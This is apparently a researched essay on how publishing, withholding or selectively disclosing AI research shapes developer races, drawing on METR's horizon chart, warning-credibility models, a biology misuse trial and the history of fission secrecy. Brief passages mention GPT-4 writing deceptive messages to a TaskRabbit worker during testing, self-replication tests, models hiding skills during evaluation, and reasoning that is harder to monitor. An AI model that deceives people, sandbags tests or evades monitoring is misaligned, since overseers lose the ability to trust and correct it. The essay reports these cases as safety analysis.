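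Testing itself can do harm. Evaluators working on GPT-4 used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. A badly run test of whether a model can copy itself onto other computers could let it do so.

To reduce competitive pressure, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers promptly tell one another about unexpected alignment failures, describing only broadly how they trained the model. For dangerous capabilities, developers would report only that a model had passed a high threshold, and hold back the details until launch. Rivals would learn less about who was slightly ahead, though news that someone had passed the threshold might still alarm them.

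### Christiano's case for sharing

Later in 2023, Christiano argued that the benefits of sharing information about language models' capabilities greatly outweigh the risk of acceleration. He was encouraging an evaluation team at his Alignment Research Center to publish more of its tests, results and accounts of what models did well or badly. He would accept the team publishing some small improvements to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, if it could not easily separate them from the results.

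He argued that developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security and other precautions. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use. Unless there is a disaster, governments will respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do. The funder Open Philanthropy made the related point that "if-then" commitments depend on accurate evaluations. In these commitments, a company promises to add safeguards if its models cross a danger threshold.

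Christiano guessed that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration it might cause. One reason was that the engineers building language models already understand them well, so publication mostly informs outsiders. Another was that faster progress now can mean slower progress later. If companies neglect an easy way to improve AI agents, unused potential builds up, which he called an overhang. When the companies start spending, they can exploit it all at once, and capabilities might jump with little warning.

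Christiano roughly estimated that speeding up agents by one day now might slow later progress by half a day. He also guessed that a day of safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because researchers could then study the dangers directly. If c is the fraction of a day regained later and v is the value of a later day relative to one now, the net gain from losing a day now is cv − 1. With c = 0.5 and v = 2, the gain is zero. Christiano was sympathetic to any value of c from 0 to 0.9, so at v = 2 the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. On these figures, speeding up agents could do either harm or good, and he discouraged anyone from doing it deliberately. His case for sharing therefore relies mainly on the value of understanding AI.

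Habryka agreed that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall, but rejected Christiano's claim that better agents were safer. Christiano expected agents to work through steps that people could read and check, while Habryka expected developers to train them on whole tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Each was partly right, because reasoning models such as o1 and R1 write out long chains of steps, but their developers trained them heavily on results, and OpenAI has since found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor in some tests.

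Most specialists in AI risk seem to have shared Christiano's conclusion, at least in 2023. Before paying for better measurements of language models, Open Philanthropy asked 47 of them whether doing so would be good or bad. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. The result may overstate support, because replies weren't anonymous and the question came from someone with influence over funding in the field. Soares, one of the undecided, feared that evaluations would give a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for responding to any danger they revealed.

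### METR's chart

The evaluation team that Christiano was advising became METR, an independent organisation that tests whether models are capable enough to pose catastrophic risks. Its best-known result is a chart of the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability. METR estimates these horizons from more than a hundred software tasks.

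METR fits a curve to each model's results. The probability of completing a task of length t is roughly 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. According to a summary of Odd Lots' *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a podcast episode with two METR staff, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. The 80% horizon lags by about two doublings, which would make it about three hours. With the corresponding β of about 1, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

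The seven-minute figure only illustrates the formula. METR (2026) warned that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, and that a few faulty tasks could make every model's 99% horizon appear to be zero. It also called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All the tasks in its main test set are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others.

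Forecasters extrapolate the chart anyway. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold at the recent rate given by Odd Lots, which is every four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecaster's prediction that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, made when the best measured model managed about five. Opus 4.6 closed more than a third of that gap early in the year. Another post, *METR Time Horizons*, takes the faster trend to suggest a median of three years until AGI, though it also predicts that progress will slow again. The writer Benjamin Todd argues that current AI is very bad at long, poorly defined work but that the graph suggests this is about to change.

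Others think the chart has too much influence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR measured how long people take by timing a small, biased sample of its own peers. METR's staff have also cautioned readers. Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" in many ways.

It is much harder to show that the chart has changed what anyone does. Odd Lots reports that investors widely use it to argue for AI investment, but doesn't identify a deal that depended on it. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's essay *2026* calls agents that can work for long periods "functionally AGI". The firm clearly cares about the ability that METR measures, but it could have formed that view by using the products. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) says that chief executives have radically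 changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments. It adds that the chart doesn't measure that possibility, and it doesn't say that the chart prompted the changes. The chart's best-documented effect is on forecasts, and a changed forecast may lead to either more investment or more caution.

The chart's popularity exposes a weakness in Christiano's argument. He saw an advantage in published evaluations mostly informing outsiders, but outsiders include investors, whose money can speed up development. The chart also makes competitors easier to compare. In 2023 a commenter worried that laboratories would compete for the best score on the team's tests. Comparisons were difficult then because the team reported only how many agents had completed each task. The current chart gives each model its own horizon, so a developer can immediately see how its models rank.

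### Why a rival may not believe a warning

Christiano's argument also requires people to believe evidence of danger, which they may doubt if it comes from a competitor that would benefit from their slowing down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examines this problem with two laboratories that each have a private early-warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

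An invented example shows why the motives of whoever issues a warning matter. Suppose a laboratory believes there is a 10% chance that the next generation of models will be dangerous. If an honest rival would issue a warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it isn't, its warning should raise the laboratory's estimate to 67%. If the rival would also exaggerate weak evidence, so that it warned half the time when there was no danger, its warning should raise the estimate only to 17%. A laboratory that would start the safety project at 50% would therefore start it only after the honest rival's warning.

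In the ICML model, the laboratories can fall into a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means that a system's response depends on its past as well as its present conditions, so it may stay the same after those conditions change. In the trap, each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold of risk for taking action. The laboratories then fail to work together on safety even after compelling warnings.

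*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion about actual accidents. In the paper, a limited AI disaster raises everyone's estimate of the danger but leaves the prize for winning in place, so it does not by itself frighten developers into the cooperation some people hope for. It can accelerate the race if developers rate their own chances above their rivals'. It helps only if it is bad enough to bring about new rules, such as liability for damage, that change what developers gain by winning.

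In the ICML model, a laboratory can also destroy trust in everything it shares by disclosing only its most alarming evidence to make a warning seem more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. In the invented example, the sceptical laboratory could run its own test, which detects a real danger 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. A positive result would raise its estimate from 17% to 64%, enough to make it act.

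A rival can most easily check a warning about a dangerous ability if it has a similar model or knows how to bring out the ability in its own. The laboratory giving the warning may therefore have to reveal the techniques that Shevlane and colleagues wanted to protect, or wait until the rival has almost caught up. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies, which could check a warning without passing on the method. The embedded evaluators that Fudenberg and Koh propose could do the same. But in their model, racing by both companies remains an equilibrium however quickly they detect each other's moves, so an evaluator can make restraint possible but can't guarantee it.

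## Why these effects are harder to assess than direct misuse

### What a trial of misuse can measure

To measure direct misuse, researchers need people like those who might do harm, a task those people would have to complete, and a comparison group working without the help being tested. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

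Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have cut the chance of success to about a quarter, or more than doubled it. People with models reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the internet group. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

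The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because hardly anyone finished. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case. But another team could repeat the trial with newer models and more people, which would reduce the uncertainty.

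The trial tested access to a product, but a similar trial could measure a paper's effect on misuse by giving the paper to half the participants. Researchers can't test structural effects this way, because they would have to show a paper to half of the AI industry and hide it from the rest.

### Long chains and shared credit

A paper usually affects catastrophic risk through many other people's decisions. For example, Google's transformer paper contributed to ChatGPT, which in turn led Google to plan faster reviews. To calculate how much the paper added to the risk, an analyst would have to estimate how much each step depended on the one before, and how much the faster reviews raised the chance of a catastrophe. Nobody has measured that effect of the reviews.

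Errors multiply along such a chain. Suppose it has five steps, and the estimate for each could easily be twice or half the true value. If all five errors go the same way, the final estimate is wrong by a factor of 32. If they are independent, they partly cancel, but the final estimate is still typically wrong by a factor of nearly five.

Misuse can also involve many steps, but researchers can test some of them separately, as Hong and colleagues did. Nuclear engineers went further in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recounts. They broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the results. This method works when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. The workshop paper argues that AI fits this assumption poorly and that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative. Its agenda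 concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks and some forms of lost control, so it doesn't try to model races between developers.

Many people also contribute to each advance, which makes it hard to say how much any one of them mattered. Suppose a new model needed a published method, an investor and a data centre. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the model, so if each gets full credit, the total is 300%. Now suppose either of two papers could have supplied the method. Removing one changes nothing, so a reviewer who considers the papers separately would judge both harmless, even though the model needed one of them.

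Even developers find it hard to say how much each factor contributed to their own progress. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's progress in the first stage of training accelerated steeply in 2026. The company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation. An outsider trying to isolate the contribution of other laboratories' papers would have far less information.

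### No industry without the paper

In a randomised trial, outside events affect both groups, so the difference between the groups still shows the treatment's effect. Publishing AI research has no such comparison group, because there is only one AI industry and its leading developers read the same papers. Analysts often compare what happened before and after an announcement instead. With this method, they would wrongly conclude that AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie prompted China's 2017 AI plan, which officials had been preparing long before the match.

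AI laboratories work on similar problems, so when one publishes a result, another may have been about to find it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that people usually find software flaws more easily than they make scientific discoveries, so independent discovery is more likely for flaws. Frontier AI research may fall somewhere in between. Research records from the laboratories that quickly followed OpenAI's o1 might show how close they were before its announcement, but companies rarely share such records with outsiders.

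### One disclosure, opposite effects

A harmful disclosure can also do good, sometimes through the same readers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, with lower scores being better. On the logarithmic scale OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company reported major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity below 0.8, and Pachocki expected more between 0.68 and 0.70.

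Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that the perplexity figures would show competitors where the company stood, but he thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they would not cross until they had better ways of monitoring their models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures even though doing so hurt its own interests. He also quoted a METR employee who praised the disclosure but was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for coordinating the pace of development.

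If developers agree on limits, figures like these could help them check that everyone is complying, provided they all test their models on the same text. Without an agreement, a competitor can use the figures to see how far behind it is and roughly where the next valuable abilities may appear. An analyst therefore has to predict how the negotiations will go before judging whether the disclosure was harmful.

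Reactions also depend on what people expect others to do. Nvidia's shares fell sharply only when DeepSeek was being widely discussed, weeks after DeepSeek had published its claim of cheap training. An investor who doubted the claim might still have sold, expecting others to believe it. Similarly, a developer may speed up because it expects its rivals to treat a paper as important, even if its own engineers think it is weak.

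Publishing an assessment of these effects can undermine it. If a laboratory announced that its next release would probably start a race, competitors might start preparing for one. The prediction would then look accurate partly because the laboratory had published it.

### No threshold for harm

Developers can set thresholds for misuse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" for biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Like the Hong trial, that threshold specifies the people, the task and the comparison. Crossing it triggers specific safeguards.

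Under the framework, which OpenAI has been rewriting, the company closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria: it has a plausible route to severe harm, the company can measure the capability with tests that closely follow the risk, the harm would be severe, it would be newly possible, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A shrinking lead fits some of these criteria poorly. Testing a model doesn't reveal how its publication will affect competitors, and a lead that falls from eight months to five may cause no visible harm for years.

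The closest category is AI self-improvement, for which OpenAI sets a speed threshold. One sign of the "Critical" level is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. But this threshold measures how much AI speeds up research, so it would miss the acceleration that one company's papers cause elsewhere.

OpenAI also keeps a list of capabilities that it studies but can't yet measure well enough to track, including the ability to hide skills during tests. Race dynamics appear neither on this list nor among the tracked capabilities, since they aren't model capabilities.

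### What OpenAI asked before releasing GPT-4

OpenAI tried to assess acceleration risk before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines this as the danger that racing will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up the arrival of advanced AI. The risk was one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch.

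OpenAI recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changes to the GPT-4 launch, such as its date, its publicity and how the model was sold, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration risk. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

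OpenAI had also learned from recent launches that quiet publicity can have only a limited effect, especially when a product gives people easy access to something new. It doesn't name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the six months of work on GPT-4, which it was holding back partly to avoid a race, and ChatGPT's release helped to start one.

A separate evaluation of international stability concluded that GPT-4 was most likely to affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed conditions that could speed up AI development, such as government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, scientists sharing practical know-how, and existing export controls.

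OpenAI gave the direction of the forecasters' predictions but not their size, and it didn't name the indicators. Outsiders therefore can't check the forecasts against what happened or tell whether another six months would have made a large difference. OpenAI launched the model without that delay, which may have been reasonable, since waiting has downsides too, but the published findings don't show how the company weighed them.

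The study also provides little evidence about the effects of research papers. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of its report, so the forecasters were judging a product launch and its publicity. The company called its approach "still experimental", which seems fair. Even so, the study shows that a developer can ask forecasters about acceleration while it can still change the launch date or the publicity.

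### What experts expect from competition

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked experts about races directly. It surveyed 272 people from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

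The experts considered 24 risks over five years. For each risk they knew about, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and again assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Average severity out of 5 | Catastrophe, no new precautions | Catastrophe, with precautions |
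|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | about 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | about 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | about 12% |

Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity, although experts gave several other risks a higher chance of catastrophe. They also expected precautions to greatly reduce this risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that this may mean experts think competition is relatively easy to control, or simply that a high starting figure has more room to fall. The experts may also have had different precautions in mind.

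The 16.6% figure includes outcomes much milder than mass death or lasting loss of control. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, as did more than a million deaths. The confidence interval, 12.0% to 21.6%, shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

The group's estimates may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues point out that those used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

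The survey is reasonable evidence that many specialists take races seriously. But it can't show how much publication contributes to them, because it covered competition as a whole.

### A calculation that can change sign

A simple formula shows what an assessment of one paper would need:

Net change in risk = (months brought forward × share not found anyway × added risk per month) − risk reduced by the paper's safety uses

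"Months brought forward" is how much sooner a dangerous capability would arrive if nobody else could have found the method. "Share not found anyway" is the fraction of that time this paper is responsible for. The figures in the example below are invented.

Suppose a method would bring a dangerous capability forward by four months, and each month of acceleration adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Safety researchers can also use the method, which reduces the chance by 0.05 points. If a competitor would have published the same method a month later, only one of the four months, or 25%, is due to the paper. The net change is (4 × 0.25 × 0.1) − 0.05, an increase of 0.05 points.

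Only the competitor's timing changes in the table.

| When the competitor would have published | Share not found anyway | Net change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 days later | 5% | −0.03 |
| About 12 days later | 10% | −0.01 |
| About 15 days later | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 month later | 25% | +0.05 |
| 2 months later | 50% | +0.15 |

In this example, publishing reduces the risk if the competitor is less than about two weeks behind and increases it if the competitor is further back. Few laboratories could estimate a rival's progress that accurately.

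The result also depends on the other inputs. If half of the speed-up were later lost, as Paul Christiano guessed might happen with AI agents, the four months would shrink to two, and the one-month case would go from an increase of 0.05 points to no change.

The formula also treats the safety benefit as fixed, but most of that benefit would have arrived anyway if the competitor's paper would have been just as useful to safety researchers. The share should then multiply both the added risk and the safety benefit, so the competitor's timing would affect the size of the paper's net effect but not whether it was harmful. The paper would be harmful if the full four months of acceleration added more risk than the full safety benefit removed.

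The formula also omits some effects, including the money that the paper attracts and the loss of a leader's head start, and it counts every month equally. Researchers shouldn't use it to produce a final number, but they can use it to find which missing fact would do most to change a decision.

### Ways to find out more

Financial economists use event studies to measure reactions to news. They choose the day an announcement came out, estimate from the wider market how a share price would otherwise have moved, and attribute the difference to the news. This could show how investors responded to a paper, provided they hadn't expected it and nothing else important happened around the same time. When Nvidia's shares fell, DeepSeek had already released too many things for an event study to isolate the effect of any one of them. Event studies would also miss much of what matters most, because safety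 work has no daily price. They would be more useful if companies released the parts of a publication on separate dates.

Researchers can use citations and replications to trace how a method spreads from one group to the next, as Cottier did for models similar to GPT-3, and Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan did for interpretability research. These records are good evidence that an idea spread, but a company that uses a method in secret leaves no citation, and authors sometimes cite work they didn't need. Comparing how long competitors took to match different models can also mislead. They matched o1 much faster than GPT-3, but the field had grown in the meantime.

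Forecasting is the only one of these methods that can inform a decision about a particular paper before it comes out. Forecasters predict what will happen if the laboratory publishes and if it doesn't, but only the predictions for the choice it makes can be tested. Good forecasters can also be badly wrong about effects that researchers later measure. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of the language-model group in the Hong trial to complete the core sequence, compared with 12% of the internet group. But the trial found no sign that the models more than doubled the success rate for the full sequence.

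Laboratories could make their forecasts easier to check by publishing the indicators and probabilities after a release. They could also randomise small decisions. For each paper in a low-risk set, a conference could choose at random whether to release the code immediately or three months later, then count how soon other groups reproduced the work. This would measure how quickly knowledge spreads, but not how much this adds to catastrophic risk. The results might also reveal little about rare breakthroughs, which are the papers people most need to assess.

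Expert surveys can cover questions for which no data exist, but experts may share the same mistaken assumptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes how a Bayesian network can make those assumptions easier to inspect. Analysts draw the causes and effects as a diagram, give each link a probability and update the estimates as evidence arrives. For a published method, the diagram might lead from rivals' access to the method, to their entry into the race, to the time developers spend on safety. Experts would still have to supply most of the probabilities, and the workshop paper warns that well-calibrated estimates are hard to obtain.

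Race experiments in the laboratory could come closest to the design of the misuse trial if researchers hid a rival's progress from a random subset of players. Fernández Domingos and Han did not do this. Even with that change, participants would be playing for modest rewards, with no investors or governments to worry about. The results could indicate whether people tend to hurry when they see a close rival, but not how much a company would hurry.

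These methods would be most useful together. If tracing showed that competitors had used a paper, their spending records showed a change soon afterwards, and people in experiments reacted in the same way, the case for a structural effect would be much stronger than any one study could make it. The combined evidence would still not give a probability of catastrophe.

### Should effects that nobody can measure restrict science?

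One could object that researchers shouldn't have to give up publishing because of harms that nobody can measure. Almost any paper could contribute to a distant disaster through some imaginable chain of events. A reviewer who accepted every such story could block any paper he disliked, and authors couldn't prove him wrong. Restrictions would immediately hurt students, small laboratories and people who might benefit from the research.

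This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about a single paper, but it doesn't show that the effects are small. Even the Hong trial, with its random groups and blind judging, would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. If researchers haven't done a comparable study of structural effects, their failure to find a large effect is even weaker evidence that there isn't one.

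Many benefits of open science are just as difficult to measure. Shevlane and Dafoe mention economic growth, international scientific cooperation and greater civilian involvement in science. No trial can show how much one AI paper contributes to any of these because, as with the harms, the causal chain is long, many other things contribute, and we can't observe what would have happened without the paper. Anyone who dismisses the harms because nobody has measured them should therefore dismiss these benefits too.

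A more sensible standard is to require stronger evidence for restrictions that are more burdensome or harder to reverse. A laboratory doesn't need a precise estimate to spend a few days asking forecasters how a release might affect its rivals, as OpenAI did, but it would need a much better case to keep a useful method secret for years. Some of the drawbacks of caution are also easier to estimate than the benefits. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead. Nobody can say how much the monitoring reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so a company that counted only what it could measure would see it only as an expense.

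## What withholding and selective publication do instead

When a laboratory keeps a result to itself, its rivals may notice that something is missing and guess what it is. If they can't tell how far ahead the laboratory is, they may assume it is far ahead and hurry. Secrecy therefore changes other people's beliefs and incentives, much as publication does. The best-documented case is from nuclear physics.

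### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

Around the end of 1938, scientists discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one new neutron, those could split other nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct how physicists tried to censor themselves.

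The idea of secrecy came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York. When he first proposed it to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought that meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work.

By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to delay printing. But a Paris group under Frédéric Joliot had just published the same finding. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. He argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results,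 Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because otherwise the Americans would see his work without sharing theirs.

At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but the journals would hold them until it was safe to print them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

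Joliot's group refused to withhold their results. They feared that somebody else would publish first and that they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. An inaccurate American news story had also convinced them that the main result was already public.

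In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research, and the same may have happened in the Soviet Union. The paper's readers were worried about what other countries would do with it, although nobody had misused it.

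A second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested hiding this, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked Fermi to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure, which would have corrected the Germans' error, might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

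That June two Berkeley physicists published a step towards making plutonium without realising that it was relevant to bombs. Protests came from as far away as Britain. They helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, who was asking journals to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee passed harmless papers and showed the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised that the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within weeks he had restricted access to American fission research, more than a year before the country entered the war and without government help.

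Authors eventually got credit. Bernstein describes in *Secrets* how the discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, though the details went unpublished until after the war. By 1946 the army wanted to relax its restrictions, and APS News (2024) quotes a statement from that year that there was "much that can be disclosed at the present time".

### A missing topic and an imaginary race

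Breit's censorship was so thorough that the absence of papers revealed it. In 1942, according to the Linda Hall Library, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for work on fission and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that these countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

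The letter deserves only limited credit for the Soviet bomb programme, which owed far more to the demonstration at Hiroshima than to the gap in the journals. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian David Holloway explains that a Soviet spy had already sent Moscow a British report on the bomb in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after hearing about German work from another source, but it still had only perhaps a thousand people in early 1945. He made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it in some way.

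Holloway also describes a paper that the censors did not stop. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had wondered whether to publish his method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, but he did. The paper became the basis of a secret memorandum that led Britain towards the bomb, and two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material.

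Secrecy also left the Americans guessing about Germany. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop fission bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence to support this and assumed that the Germans knew as much as he did. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American project. At about that time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort. British intelligence had largely dismissed the German programme by the end of 1943, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wrote in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final. In November 1944, investigators who had followed the Allied armies into Europe reached the same conclusion as the British.

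For more than two years, then, the United States was partly racing a competitor that had dropped out. The formal models assume that a team with private information still has a sensible idea of how strong its rivals might be. Compton didn't, so he made a frightening guess. A German announcement would probably not have helped, since the Americans would have had no reason to believe it.

It is also unclear how well secrecy hid the Manhattan Project from Germany. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, points out that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it knew nothing of the Allied effort. German officials might have received reports and not believed them.

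### Two models held back

AI companies have withheld models mostly to prevent misuse, but these decisions have also affected competitors. The two best-known cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

OpenAI at first held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It also presented the decision as an experiment in responsible publication. It released the model in four stages between February and November 2019, from about 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion. Newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release, which gave GPT-2 much more publicity than a text generator would normally have received. Bostrom had noted three years earlier that trying to keep something secret can draw attention to it.

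The delay gave OpenAI little advantage. The Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a model of the same size and very similar design, in May 2019, and the two Brown University students released their copy in August. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper, so competitors mainly needed data and computing time. Some academics accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI replied that researchers needed to practise careful release before models became more dangerous. When it published the full version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could take that as proof that the caution had been unnecessary, although OpenAI could say that the delay had given it time to check.

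Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos Preview was stronger. In April 2026 it announced that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including large technology companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other AI developers had similar models. The announcement alarmed people outside the AI industry, and American financial officials discussed the model with the heads of major banks.

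Within weeks, OpenAI offered vetted users its own cybersecurity model. By about the end of April, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed roughly as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's hacking tests. OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic's announcement, so the short gap is only weak evidence that the news sped up its development.

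Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as fear-based marketing. The security company AISLE reported that much smaller open models could recognise some of the same flaws when shown the relevant code. That weakens the claim that Mythos Preview was unique, but searching a whole program for a flaw is much harder than recognising one in a short extract. Anthropic may have benefited from the publicity, but the danger was real. The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell. In its tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a long simulated attack on a company's network, though it didn't succeed every time.

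In both cases the company withheld the model and advertised what it could do. This may well protect the public from misuse, but it does little to make a race less intense. Rivals learn that the capability exists, and the claim that it is too dangerous to release makes the news more alarming. Restricted access can help a company keep its lead, because competitors find it harder to train on the outputs of a model they can't use.

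### The laboratories stop explaining their methods

OpenAI left the technical details of GPT-4 out of its March 2023 report, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Both reasons favored leaving out the same details, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each one mattered. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition but would become as important. OpenAI also planned to give more technical details to third parties, who would advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

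OpenAI still told its rivals a good deal. It announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, and it released its testing software. It also reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error using small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is a model's error in predicting text, C is the computation used in training, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the small models. Competitors didn't learn OpenAI's training method, but they learned that a company could test its own method cheaply before paying for an enormous training run, which would reassure anyone deciding whether to finance one.

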